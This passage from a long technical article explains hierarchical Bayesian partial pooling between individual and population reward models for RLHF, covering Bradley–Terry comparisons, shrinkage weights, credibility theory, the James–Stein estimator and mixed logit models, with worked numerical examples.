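# Hierarchical Bayesian partial pooling between individual and population reward models

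## What problem does partial pooling solve in reward learning?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it first on a very large body of text, then on examples of good answers, and then, usually, on people's judgements about which of its answers are better. This last stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, relies on a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number that is higher for answers people tend to prefer. Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. If the reward model's scores misrepresent what people want, the language model is likely to learn the same errors.

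People have different preferences. For example, some readers want a long, thorough answer, and others want two sentences. A developer can ignore these differences and fit one reward model to everyone, or fit a separate model for each person. Partial pooling is a compromise between the two. It estimates each person's preferences from their own data, then pulls that estimate toward the population average, more strongly when the person has given less data. The case for partial pooling depends on how developers fit reward models and how much data each person supplies.

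### From comparisons to a reward model

Most reward models learn from comparisons, in which a person says which of two answers they prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a review for statisticians, explain that comparisons are practical because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one.

To get from choices to scores, developers nearly always use the Bradley–Terry model. Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the history in Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Write x for a prompt, y and y′ for two answers to it, and r(x, y) for the reward of an answer. The model is

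P(y preferred to y′) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal its reward minus the other answer's reward. The chance of choosing the higher-reward answer is 73% when the rewards differ by 1 and 88% when they differ by 2, and equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance. Adding ten points to every reward changes none of these probabilities, so we can learn only differences in reward from comparisons.

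Now suppose a developer has n comparisons. In comparison i the prompt was x_i, the person chose answer a_i, and the person rejected answer b_i. The log-likelihood of a reward function r is

ℓ(r) = Σ_i log σ( r(x_i, a_i) − r(x_i, b_i) ),

and training is a search for the r that makes this sum as large as possible. Often it helps to write the reward as a weighted sum of features, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y). The features φ may be thousands of numbers from inside a neural network, or plain properties such as length, in which case the weights θ are taste coefficients. Either way the problem becomes a logistic regression on the difference in features between the chosen and the rejected answer.

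The index i in that sum identifies each comparison but not who made it. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026), a workshop paper on correcting for this, remarks that the standard objective "drops the annotator index". The omission is rarely necessary. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin et al., 2025) writes the dataset with and without rater IDs and notes that the IDs only make explicit information that the collection process already used.

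Without the annotator index, the reward model is trained on an average. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives each annotator their own probability of preferring y to y′. The pooled probability is the mean of these, and the developer fits a single reward function to the pooled preferences. Averaging loses nothing if everyone has the same preferences. Liu and colleagues call this the assumption of homogeneous feedback, and they doubt that it holds in practice, since annotators differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency. Barreto and colleagues illustrate the problem with a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. Always giving the majority's answer leaves 49% of people unhappy every time, while mixing the answers in proportion leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

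### Two people who disagree about length

Suppose Ruth likes long answers and Omar likes short ones. The answers differ only in length, and each person's reward is θ times length, where θ is 1 for Ruth and −1 for Omar. When two answers are one unit apart in length, Ruth picks the longer one 73% of the time and Omar picks it 27% of the time.

This is a toy case, but real users also disagree. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, fitted a choice model to about 115,000 votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. They found that users differ in their preferences for length, tables and even accuracy.

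Complete pooling fits one reward model to everyone's data without accounting for who provided it. If Ruth and Omar make equally many comparisons, the longer answer wins half the time, the estimate of θ is 0, and the model predicts a coin flip for both of them. This is correct for the pair on average but describes neither person well. More data will not help, because the estimate will only converge to 0. If Ruth supplies three quarters of the comparisons, the pooled estimate moves to about 0.47, and the model wrongly predicts that Omar prefers longer answers. A system that must choose an answer length without any information about who is asking can satisfy these two at most half the time, while one that gives Ruth the longer answer and Omar the shorter one succeeds 73% of the time.

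The no-pooling approach fits each person's reward model to that person's data alone. With thousands of comparisons per person, it would recover the true values of 1 and −1 almost exactly. But suppose Ruth has made only five comparisons, each between answers that differ in length by one unit. If she chose the longer answer k times, her separate estimate is log(k / (5 − k)), which ranges from −∞ when k = 0 to ∞ when k = 5.

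Partial pooling combines the same five choices with the population distribution, which is the distribution of θ across people. Suppose tastes for length follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so Ruth and Omar are each one standard deviation from the mean. The partially pooled estimate below is the most probable value of Ruth's θ given her choices and that bell curve.

| Longer answers chosen, out of 5 | Chance of this, given Ruth's true θ of 1 | No pooling | Partial pooling |
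|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | −∞ | −1.18 |
| 1 | 1.9% | −1.39 | −0.68 |
| 2 | 10.4% | −0.41 | −0.22 |
| 3 | 28.3% | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 38.4% | 1.39 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 20.9% | ∞ | 1.18 |

About one time in eight, Ruth's own data give an estimate with the wrong sign, as if she disliked long answers. About one time in five, she picks the longer answer in every comparison, and no finite estimate exists because the likelihood keeps rising as θ grows. Partial pooling cannot repair a wrong sign, but it keeps the error small and always gives a finite estimate. Weighted by the probabilities of the six possible outcomes, its mean squared error is 0.43, against 1 for complete pooling (which always estimates 0) and infinity for no pooling. The pull toward the population mean also weakens as data accumulate. If Ruth chose the longer answer 40 times out of 50, her separate estimate would again be 1.39, but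 the partially pooled one would rise from 0.68 to 1.24.

This example favors partial pooling in two ways. First, it treats the population distribution as known, but in practice an analyst has to estimate it from many more than two people. Second, Ruth is fairly unusual. For someone who doesn't care about length, the complete-pooling estimate of 0 is exactly right, and giving any weight to five noisy choices makes the estimate worse.

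Statisticians often describe complete pooling and no pooling as special cases of partial pooling. A tutorial for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian statistics, explains this using the population variance. Complete pooling corresponds to a variance of zero, where everyone is the same, and no pooling to an infinite variance, where other people's data carry no information about Ruth. Partial pooling estimates the variance from the data, so the amount of pooling is not fixed in advance.

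Outside reward learning, *Multilevel (hierarchical) modeling* (Gelman, 2004) compares all three methods on measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in 919 houses across 85 Minnesota counties, with counties in place of people. One county had only two measurements, and no pooling gave it an implausibly high average. When Gelman predicted single measurements left out of the fit, the typical error (root mean square, on a log scale) was 0.84 with complete pooling, 0.86 with no pooling and 0.79 with partial pooling, a modest gain. Perhaps more striking, no pooling predicted slightly worse than complete pooling even though the counties do differ. The comparison also slightly favored no pooling, because Gelman had to exclude from it the measurements that method needed to produce an estimate.

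### How little one person supplies

With language models, most people provide little data, like the county with two houses rather than one with hundreds. An early public release of Chatbot Arena data holds 33,000 conversations from 13,383 users, or about two and a half each. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for personal reward models partly from this release. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, they say that a method often has between 5 and 15 comparisons to learn a person from. They kept only users with at least five comparisons and then dropped the comparisons that seemed least personal. The remaining Arena users had a median of 7 comparisons.

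Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) tried no pooling anyway in *Personalized Benchmarking*. They took the 115 users out of those 13,383 who had voted at least 25 times and fitted a separate Bradley–Terry model to each user's votes to rank language models. The individual rankings had an average correlation of just 0.04 with the ranking from everyone's votes, which they read as strong evidence that people's preferences diverge. They may be right, but each fit had to rank up to 20 language models from a few dozen votes, and the noise from so few votes would push the correlation toward zero even if all 115 people had identical tastes. Elo, a different rating method, gave an average correlation of 0.43 from the same votes, which suggests that a good part of the divergence comes from the estimation.

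The best public source for questions of this kind is PRISM, a dataset that links each rating to the person who gave it. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers, born in 75 countries, in late 2023. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and values and was then asked to hold six conversations with language models, some on neutral topics and some on values or controversial subjects. In the opening turn, up to four models answered, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100. In later turns, they rated two answers at a time from the model they had liked best. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored answers from 21 models, with participants identified by pseudonymous IDs.

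That comes to about 46 ratings per person, for a task that took 70 minutes on average. In the filtered version that Raj uses, 1,394 people each supplied between 6 and 144 ratings. Analysts can create comparisons by pairing answers that a person rated in the same turn. Ryan and colleagues did this, dropped pairs that had nearly equal scores or looked uncontroversial, and were left with a median of 22 comparisons per person. PRISM would be a poor place to look for people like Ruth and Omar, because Kirk and colleagues instructed the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer so that length would not affect the ratings.

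These counts are small compared with the size of a reward model. Liu and colleagues report that a fairly small language model, with seven billion parameters, provides 4,096 features for scoring an answer. A reward model that only weights those features has 4,096 unknowns, and developers commonly train the rest of the network as well. With 22 comparisons and 4,096 weights, some set of weights will almost certainly reproduce all 22 choices. This would be equally true if the person had chosen at random, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the model has learned anything about them.

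One response is to give each person far fewer parameters and share the rest. Fradkin and colleagues give each user 17 coefficients of their own, covering accuracy, style and attributes of the language model. But the median Arena user in the benchmark above has only 7 comparisons, so a smaller model reduces the data shortage without removing it. For a new user with no comparisons, a model without pooling has no basis for estimating preferences, whereas partial pooling starts from the population. For example, one benchmark method in *Agentic-Priors* (2026) fits a choice model to existing users and uses the estimated mean and covariance of their tastes as the starting point for every new user.

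A personal estimate may not be worth the effort. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM participants to try language models trained on their earlier ratings. Adapting to the individual gave only marginal gains over training on everyone's ratings together.

### Where the idea comes from, and the notation

Statisticians have developed the theory of shrinkage since the 1950s, psychometricians have modeled how test-takers and raters differ, and researchers in marketing and econometrics have built choice models in which tastes vary from person to person. Liu and colleagues suggest that research on human feedback develop its connection to hierarchical models and random-effects comparison models, in which each person's parameters come from a population distribution. However, Fang and colleagues leave differences between judges out of most of their survey because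 the statistical foundations "remain largely open".

Throughout, θ_j denotes the true parameters of person j's reward model, such as Ruth's taste for length. Across people, θ_j has mean μ and variance τ², so τ² is large when people's true parameters differ widely. An estimate of θ_j from person j's data alone has sampling variance v, which falls as the person provides more data. When people have provided different amounts, v becomes v_j. When θ_j contains several coefficients, μ is a vector and a covariance matrix replaces τ². Partial pooling averages the person's own estimate and μ, with weight ω = τ²/(τ² + v) on the person's own estimate and 1 − ω on μ.

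## How does shrinkage decide how much to trust one person's data?

When the population distribution and the errors are both normal (bell-shaped), a short calculation gives the formula for the pooling weight ω. Comparisons also require an approximation, so the example here uses numerical scores.

### Deriving the weight

Suppose Ruth reads a short and a long version of n different answers, and each time reports how many points better the long one is. Each report equals her true taste θ_j plus independent noise with variance σ². Her average report y_j is the no-pooling estimate, and its sampling variance is v = σ²/n. The model has two parts:

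θ_j ~ N(μ, τ²)

y_j given θ_j ~ N(θ_j, v)

The first line describes how tastes vary across people, and the second how Ruth's average varies around her own taste. Bayes' rule multiplies the two densities, so the posterior density of θ_j (its distribution once Ruth's data are in) is proportional to

exp( −(y_j − θ_j)² / 2v − (θ_j − μ)² / 2τ² ).

The exponent is quadratic in θ_j, which means that the posterior is also normal. Write m for its mean and s² for its variance. Matching the coefficients of θ_j² and θ_j gives

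1/s² = 1/v + 1/τ² and m = s² ( y_j/v + μ/τ² ).

Statisticians call the reciprocal of a variance the precision. Precisions add, and the posterior mean weights each source of information by its precision. Substituting ω = τ²/(τ² + v) simplifies both results:

posterior mean = ω y_j + (1 − ω) μ

posterior variance = ω v

Since v = σ²/n, the weight also equals n / (n + σ²/τ²). The ratio σ²/τ² is the number of observations that the population distribution is worth. If the ratio is 4, the population distribution is as informative about Ruth as four of her own reports, and she needs more than four reports before her own data outweigh the population.

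The weight does not depend on y_j, so estimates based on the same amount of data are pulled toward the mean by the same proportion, however far from it they start. This follows from the normal assumption. An estimate far from the mean therefore moves a greater distance, even when the person's tastes really are unusual.

Now take τ² = 1 and σ² = 4. If we put any weight w on the personal estimate and 1 − w on μ, the mean squared error, averaged over people, is

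w² v + (1 − w)² τ².

The first term is noise from the person's own data, and the second is the error from treating them as average. The sum is v with no pooling (w = 1) and τ² with complete pooling (w = 0). It is smallest at w = ω, where it equals ωv.

| Observations n | Sampling variance v | Pooling weight ω | Error, no pooling | Error, complete pooling | Error, partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
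| 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 4 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 64 | 0.0625 | 0.94 | 0.0625 | 1 | 0.059 |

With four observations, using only the population mean and using only the person's own data give equally large errors, and partial pooling halves that error. It can never reduce the error of the better method by more than half, because τ²v/(τ² + v) is never less than half of the smaller variance. Partial pooling improves little on the population mean alone when there is one observation, and little on the personal data alone when there are 64.

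### The same weight in insurance

Actuaries derived this weight decades before statisticians studied shrinkage. In *The Theory of Experience Rating* (1918), Whitney considered how to price workers' compensation insurance for a single business, such as a machine shop. The insurer knows the average accident rate for all machine shops and this shop's own record, and the two usually differ. Whitney assumed that shops' true accident rates are normally distributed around the class average. The resulting price moves a fraction z = Pn/(Pn + K) of the way from the class rate to the shop's own rate, where Pn is the expected number of accidents for a shop of that size. Actuaries call z the credibility of the shop's record. It has the same form as ω, with K in place of σ²/τ².

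In *A Bayesian View of Credibility*, written in the 1960s, Mayerson says actuaries developed these methods in isolation from statisticians. Mayerson also expresses prior knowledge as a number of observations. If an insurer puts the accident frequency at 10% with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, its prior knowledge is equivalent to 3,597 observations, but to only 222 if the standard deviation is two percentage points.

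This weighting does not require either distribution to be normal, because the error formula above uses only variances. Bühlmann (1965), in *Experience Rating and Credibility*, looked for the estimate of the form a + b·y_j with the least expected squared error and found b = n/(n + k), where k is the average variance within a risk divided by the variance between risks. When the distributions are not normal, though, a nonlinear estimate may do better than any weighted average.

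The actuaries lacked a good way to find the constant, K. Whitney thought it impossible in practice to measure the spread of true rates within each class, and concluded that actuaries would have to set K by judgment. Bühlmann remarked that nobody had yet worked on estimating the two variances from data.

### Estimating how much people differ

Empirical Bayes estimates the population distribution from the same data that it will later help to interpret. Personal estimates vary across people both because tastes differ and because each estimate contains noise, so their variance is τ² + v. Subtracting the noise leaves

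estimated τ² = (observed variance of the y_j) − (average sampling variance).

An analyst can usually estimate the sampling variance from the scatter of each person's repeated scores around their own average. The estimate of μ is the average of the y_j, or a weighted average if some people gave more data than others.

A baseball example from Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, illustrates the subtraction. They took 18 major league players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season and tried to predict each player's batting average (the share of at-bats that produce a hit) for the rest of the season. The early averages ranged from 0.156 to 0.400, with a variance of 0.00485. Luck alone would produce a variance of 0.265 × 0.735 / 45 = 0.00433 for a player with the group's average ability, 0.265. Subtracting this leaves 0.00052,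 a standard deviation in true ability of only about 0.023, so most of the spread in the early averages was due to luck.

The subtraction can give a negative number. If the true variance between players were 0.00052, about two in five fresh samples of 18 players would have an observed variance below 0.00433 and so give a negative result. A variance cannot be negative, so Morris (1983), in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*, replaces any negative result with zero. Every ω is then zero and the method becomes complete pooling. A zero means that the estimates vary no more than they would from noise alone, which is weak evidence that people are alike if there are few people or the noise is large.

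When there are few people, the formula also shrinks their estimates too much on average. The weight on the mean, v/(τ² + v), is a convex function of τ², so errors in estimating τ² raise that weight on average, even when the overestimates and underestimates balance. Morris corrects for this by multiplying the weight on the mean by (k − 3)/(k − 1), where k is the number of people. For the 18 baseball players, the factor is 15/17, which raises ω from 0.11 to 0.21. For the 1,394 PRISM raters that Raj analyzes, the factor is 0.999 and makes no practical difference.

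Moderate errors in τ² increase the mean squared error only slightly, because ω is the weight that minimizes it. Using another weight w adds (w − ω)²(τ² + v), which is small when w is close to ω. In the example with four observations, overestimating τ² by 20% moves the weight from 0.50 to 0.55 and the error from 0.500 to 0.504. Even an estimate twice the true value raises the error only to 0.556.

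The estimate of τ² is also more accurate with many people. A textbook chapter, *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, shows that estimating τ² rather than knowing it increases error by exactly a fraction 2v/(kτ²) when all k people have the same sampling variance v and μ is known. When τ² = v, that is 20% for ten people and 0.2% for a thousand. In Raj's simulation, which imitates PRISM and its very unequal numbers of ratings, the average increase was also about 0.2%, and the largest in 100 runs was 1.7%. These figures account only for sampling error in τ² and assume that the population model has the right form.

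### When people give different amounts of data

When v_j differs from person to person, Morris estimates τ² by iteration. The analyst guesses τ², gives each person a weight of 1/(v_j + τ²), computes μ and a new τ² from the weighted data, and repeats until the estimates stop changing appreciably, usually after four to eight rounds.

Unequal weights can change the order of the estimates. Efron and Morris illustrate this with rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 36 cities in El Salvador. The city with the highest observed rate was 29% above the expected level, but its standard error was 30 percentage points. The next city was 21% above, with a standard error of 4 points. The weights on the two cities' own data were 0.12 and 0.90, so after shrinkage the first city was 3.5% above the expected level and the second was 19% above.

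Shrinkage would rely less on the data of a user who had given five ratings than on that of a user who had given fifty. In PRISM, Raj estimates how strongly each person's ratings respond to a shared reward model's score. For the people with the least informative data, the sampling variance of this slope is about four times τ², the variance in true slopes between people. This gives them a pooling weight of about 0.2, so their estimated slopes depend mostly on other people's data.

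### The James–Stein theorem

The argument so far has assumed that people's tastes come from a population distribution. In *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean* (1956), Stein proved the more surprising result that the usual estimator can be improved on even without this assumption. James and Stein gave an explicit formula for a better estimator in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss* (1961).

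Take k fixed, unknown parameters θ_1, …, θ_k, with k at least 3. For each there is an independent, normally distributed estimate y_j with the same known variance v. Pick any point μ before seeing the data, let S = Σ_j (y_j − μ)², and estimate each parameter by

μ + ( 1 − (k − 2)v / S ) (y_j − μ).

The theorem states that the expected total squared error, summed over all k parameters, is lower than that of the separate estimates y_j for every possible set of true values. The total for the separate estimates is kv. For the James–Stein estimator it is

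kv − (k − 2)² v² E[1/S],

and the amount subtracted is always positive. The gain is largest when every θ_j equals μ, where the total falls to 2v however many parameters there are. It fades toward zero as the parameters spread out and S grows. With two parameters the subtracted term vanishes, and James and Stein report that for one or two parameters no estimator improves on the separate estimates everywhere. If μ is the average of the y_j instead of a point fixed beforehand, k − 3 replaces k − 2 and the theorem needs at least four parameters.

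The formula is a form of empirical Bayes. If the parameters came from a population with variance τ², (k − 2)v/S would be an unbiased estimate of v/(τ² + v), the weight on the mean. Stein showed that the rule lowers the total error even if no such population exists.

Efron and Morris applied the version that shrinks toward the average to their 18 players, after a transformation that makes the sampling variances nearly equal. The total squared prediction error, in units of the sampling variance, was 17.56 for the early averages and 5.01 for the shrunken ones. Shrinkage brought the prediction closer for 15 of the 18 players. Roberto Clemente had the highest early average, 0.400. His shrunken prediction was 0.290, and he went on to hit 0.346. Thurman Munson was near the bottom at 0.178. His shrunken prediction was 0.244, and he went on to hit 0.316.

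Predicting the group average for every player, which is complete pooling, achieves most of the 3.5-fold reduction in error. On the original scale of batting averages, the total squared error is 0.076 for the players' own averages, 0.024 for the group average of 0.265, and 0.021 for the James–Stein estimates. Using each player's own data as well therefore cut the error from 0.024 by only about an eighth. Efron and Morris also say that they chose their examples expecting the method to do well. The comparison favors shrinkage more than Gelman's radon test does, because a player's average over several hundred later at-bats contains little luck, whereas a single radon measurement contains a lot of noise that no method can predict.

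Shrinkage also gives shorter intervals. The posterior variance ωv treats μ and τ² as known, so Morris adds terms for the error in estimating them. The term for τ² grows with a player's distance from the average, where an error in the weight matters most. The 95% intervals were 37% shorter than the usual ones and contained the later averages of all 18 players. Munson's interval, 0.152 to 0.320, contained his later average, but the usual interval for him, 0.046 to 0.304, did not.

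### A guarantee for the total only

The theorem guarantees a lower expected total error, but shrinkage can still make one person's estimate worse. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* includes a simulation with ten parameters, nine of them between −0.81 and 1.89 and the tenth at 4. Over a thousand repetitions with v = 1, shrinkage toward zero reduced the average total error from 10.12 to 8.13. The error fell for each of the first nine parameters but almost doubled for the tenth, from 1.08 to 2.04. Efron and Morris estimate that, with k parameters, the worst-case error for a single parameter is about k/4 times the error of its separate estimate, so the possible harm to one person grows with the size of the group.

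This is compatible with the table above, where partial pooling always had the lowest error, because the table averages over people. Shrinkage lowers the expected error for someone about whom nothing is known yet, but raises it for a particular person with unusual tastes each time the same model serves them.

Morris also points out that the James–Stein estimator loses its guarantee if one person's error counts even twice as much as the average of the others'. A developer who cares especially about some group of users therefore cannot rely on the theorem.

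The second is the requirement of equal sampling variances, which data from real users almost never meet. Some estimators keep the guarantee for equally weighted errors when the variances differ, but they have to shrink precise estimates more than noisy ones, which Morris calls absurd. In practice, the case for shrinking the estimate for a user with five ratings more than for a user with fifty therefore depends on the population distribution being roughly right. Morris warns that a badly chosen population can destroy the benefit. Adding a pitcher to the 18 players, for example, would probably worsen the estimates for everyone, since pitchers are usually much weaker hitters.

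### Several tastes at once

When θ_j contains several taste coefficients, let T be their covariance matrix across people and V_j the covariance matrix of the errors in the person's own estimates y_j. The derivation goes through as before, with matrices in place of variances:

posterior mean = μ + Ω_j (y_j − μ), where Ω_j = T (T + V_j)⁻¹

posterior covariance = Ω_j V_j

With a single coefficient, Ω_j is the pooling weight ω. With several coefficients, its diagonal entries describe how much a person's data on one feature count toward the estimate of their taste for that feature, and its off-diagonal entries describe how much those data count toward the estimates of their other tastes.

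Suppose people's tastes for long answers and for tables each have mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.6 across the population. Ruth has rated only answers without tables. Her ratings alone give an estimate of 2 for length, with sampling variance 1. Partial pooling halves that estimate to 1, as it would if length were the only feature. It also moves her estimate for tables from 0 to 0.6, because people who like long answers tend to like tables too. The variance of her estimate for tables falls from 1 to 0.82.

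Now let Ruth rate a few answers with tables, which give an estimate of −1 with a sampling variance of 4, independent of the error for length. Then

Ω_j = [ 0.48  0.06 ; 0.25  0.17 ],

where the first row is for length and the second for tables. Her estimate for length becomes 0.48 × 2 − 0.06 × 1 = 0.90. Her estimate for tables becomes 0.25 × 2 − 0.17 × 1 = 0.33. If we had shrunk the two tastes separately, the estimate for tables would have been −0.2. The correlation has reversed its sign, because her ratings of length are more precise and they point the other way. If she really is someone who likes long prose and dislikes tables, the method will need more of her ratings to find out.

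If tastes are uncorrelated across people and the errors are uncorrelated too, Ω_j is diagonal and each coefficient can be shrunk on its own. Raj shrinks the slope and baseline offset in each PRISM rater's calibration separately because their fitted values had a correlation of only 0.09. Noise in the fitted values can hide part of a real correlation, but if the true correlation is also close to 0.09, ignoring it loses little accuracy.

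Estimating the correlations requires data from many people. The 17 coefficients per user in the Arena study by Fradkin and colleagues have 17 variances and 136 covariances. A reward model with 4,096 features would have about 8.4 million variances and covariances, far too many to estimate from any existing set of raters. An analyst therefore has to restrict T, for instance by assuming that most tastes are uncorrelated or that a few underlying dimensions account for them.

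## How does pooling work when people give comparisons instead of scores?

A comparison shows which of two answers Ruth prefers, but not by how much. Her tastes can still come from a normal population distribution, but her choices now follow the Bradley–Terry model, so the exact formula for the pooling weight no longer applies. Partial pooling instead requires an integral, and the weight on her own data depends on which answers she compared as well as how many.

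### Two hierarchical Bradley–Terry models

Psychometricians often ask many people to compare the same few items. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, reviews the models they use and illustrates them with 303 students in Vienna, who compared six universities in pairs as places to spend a semester abroad. In a model that Böckenholt proposed in 2001, person j's reward for item k is a common value plus a random personal deviation:

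r_jk = μ_k + U_jk, where U_j ~ N(0, Σ_U).

Σ_U is the covariance matrix of the deviations across people. Person j prefers item k to item l with probability σ(r_jk − r_jl). The same deviation U_jk enters every comparison that involves item k, so a student who chose London over Paris is more likely than average to choose London over Milan. If the person chose item a_i over item b_i in comparison i, the likelihood of all their choices is

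L_j = ∫ [ Π_i σ( r_j,a_i − r_j,b_i ) ] N(U_j; 0, Σ_U) dU_j.

Since comparisons reveal only differences in reward, they cannot distinguish a student who likes all six universities from one who dislikes them all.

This model works when many people judge the same items. A language model writes nearly every answer afresh, and Ruth's deviation for an answer that nobody will see again does not help predict her next choice. Reward models therefore need the version with random taste coefficients. Let d_i = φ(x_i, a_i) − φ(x_i, b_i) be the features of the chosen answer minus those of the rejected one. Then

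θ_j ~ N(μ, T), and person j prefers a_i to b_i with probability σ(θ_j · d_i).

Economists know this model as the mixed logit. The likelihood of one person's choices is

L_j(μ, T) = ∫ [ Π_i σ(θ · d_i) ] N(θ; μ, T) dθ,

and the log-likelihood of the whole dataset is the sum of log L_j over people. Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, use this form for repeated choices by the same customer. The product is inside the integral because one set of tastes lies behind all of a person's choices. If we integrated over θ separately for each comparison, ten choices by Ruth would count as one choice each by ten strangers.

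Unlike the normal likelihood for scores, the logistic function σ does not combine with a normal population distribution to give another normal distribution. Even for a single comparison, the average of σ over a normal distribution has no general closed form, but *Marginally Interpretable Generalized Linear Mixed Models* (2016) uses Pirjol's recursion to get exact values on an evenly spaced grid of means. For instance, if the log-odds of choosing the longer answer have mean 1 and variance 1 across people, the share who choose it is exactly 1 − e^(−1/2)/2, or about 69.7%. The recursion gives no value for a mean of 0.9 with the same variance, because that mean is not on the grid.

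The integral also has one dimension per taste coefficient. For the six universities, Cattelan counts 303 five-dimensional integrals, one per student. The Arena study by Fradkin and colleagues has 17 coefficients per user, so each user would require a 17-dimensional integral. Analysts therefore approximate such integrals, for instance by averaging over random draws of θ.

### What a mixed logit can approximate

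The mixed logit seems to give up very little generality. In *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, McFadden and Train (2000) consider people who always choose the option with the highest utility, where utility depends continuously on the option's attributes, the person's characteristics and factors the analyst cannot observe. They assume that attributes and characteristics are bounded, the number of options has an upper limit, and ties have zero probability. They prove that, for any tolerance η > 0, some mixed logit has choice probabilities within η of the true ones in every choice set. The proof approximates the utility function with a polynomial and adds a small amount of logistic-type noise.

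The theorem allows the analyst to choose both the features and the distribution of the coefficients, so it does not guarantee that a mixed logit with a given set of features and normally distributed tastes will be a close approximation. McFadden and Train note that it gives no practical guidance on which family of distributions to use or how many terms to include. They also warn that the data may not determine the parameters, and that estimates can grow without limit if the features explain choices perfectly, though they consider this last problem rare because any real model leaves something out.

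Fixing the features can seriously restrict which preferences the model can represent. Suppose three answers to a prompt have 50, 200 and 800 words, and reward is θ times length. No value of θ makes the middle answer anyone's favorite, because its reward always lies between the other two. Mixing over people does not help, however varied they are. Adding the square of length as another feature makes it possible for someone to prefer the middle answer.

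*Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) shows that, for any fixed set of options, a mixed logit that is linear in its features can approximate every pattern of rational choice across choice sets only if the options' feature vectors are affinely independent. This requires the number of features to be at least the number of options minus one. In an application to four DVDs described by two features, the model could not represent half of the possible preference rankings. Seventeen features therefore suffice for at most 18 answers to a prompt, and a language model can write far more. A reward model with thousands of features avoids this limit but, as noted above, has millions of variances and covariances to estimate.

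### What one comparison is worth

Suppose length is the only feature and the chosen answer exceeds the rejected one by d units. The log-likelihood of that choice is log σ(θd). Its first derivative with respect to θ is (1 − p)d, where p = σ(θd) is the probability of the choice that Ruth made, and its second derivative is −p(1 − p)d². The information in one comparison is therefore

p(1 − p)d².

Information adds across comparisons and has the same role as precision had for scores. When d = 1, each comparison provides at most 1/4 unit of information, which happens when the person is equally likely to choose either answer. Such a comparison is at most as informative as a numerical score with a noise variance of 4, the value used in the previous section's table of pooling weights. If the between-person variance is 1, Ruth needs at least four comparisons before her own data count as much as the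 population distribution. Because she picks the longer answer 73% of the time, each comparison provides only 0.197 units of information, and she needs about five.

A comparison is more informative when the two answers differ more in length, up to a point. For Ruth, a difference of half a unit gives 0.06 units of information, and a difference of two units gives 0.42. The maximum is 0.44, at about 2.4 units. At five units the information falls to 0.17, because she would choose the longer answer more than 99% of the time and we learn little from her choice. Comparisons between answers of the same length give no information about her taste for length, however many she makes.

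Revelt and Train simulated customers with known tastes to see how quickly estimates of those tastes improve with more choices. Each customer chose among three options, and the uncertain coefficients had a variance of 1 across customers. Using the population mean for every customer gave an average error of 0.8 in a coefficient. The error fell to about 0.72 after one choice per customer, 0.45 after ten, 0.35 after twenty and 0.25 after fifty. These simulations treated the population distribution as known, so an analyst who had to estimate it would have somewhat larger errors with the same number of choices.

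With several features, a normal approximation around the peak of the posterior gives

posterior covariance ≈ ( T⁻¹ + Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) d_i d_iᵀ )⁻¹.

This has the same structure as the result for scores, except that the sum over comparisons replaces the precision of the person's own estimate. Each comparison adds information only along its own d_i, so we may have plenty of data on one combination of a person's tastes and none on another.

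For example, suppose that tastes for length and for tables are uncorrelated across people, each with variance 1. Ruth makes 20 comparisons in which the longer answer is always the one with a table, so each d_i is either (1, 1) or (−1, −1). If p(1 − p) = 0.2 for each comparison, the variance of the sum of her two tastes falls from 2 to 0.22, and the estimate of this sum depends mostly on her own choices. The variance of the difference between her tastes remains 2. We know that she likes long answers with tables, but not whether she likes the length or the tables. Partial pooling leaves her estimated difference at the population average, and another thousand such comparisons would not change that.

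The position of the peak shows the same thing. The most probable θ satisfies

θ = μ + T Σ_i (1 − p_i) d_i.

Each choice moves the estimate away from the population mean in proportion to 1 − p_i, the probability that the model gave to the opposite choice, so a choice that was already nearly certain under the model hardly moves it. The direction of the move is T d_i, so correlations in T can let evidence about length change the estimate for tables, as they did with scores. But 22 comparisons, the median in the PRISM benchmark by Ryan and colleagues, can move the estimate in at most 22 independent directions. If the reward model has 4,096 features, the estimate in the other 4,074 or more directions comes entirely from the population.

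### A person who always picks the longer answer

If a person chooses the answer that is one unit longer in every comparison, their separate estimate is infinite, as Ruth's was when she made five such choices in a row. Cattelan describes the same problem in sports, where a player who wins every match gets an infinite rating. The problem is common in small datasets. Ruth would still pick the longer answer every time in about 11% of cases with seven comparisons, which is the median for Arena users in the benchmark by Ryan and colleagues. When there are more features than comparisons, the problem is almost unavoidable, because some set of weights fits every choice.

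A normal population distribution prevents this. If its mean is 0 and its variance is 1, the most probable θ after n such choices solves θ = n(1 − σ(θ)).
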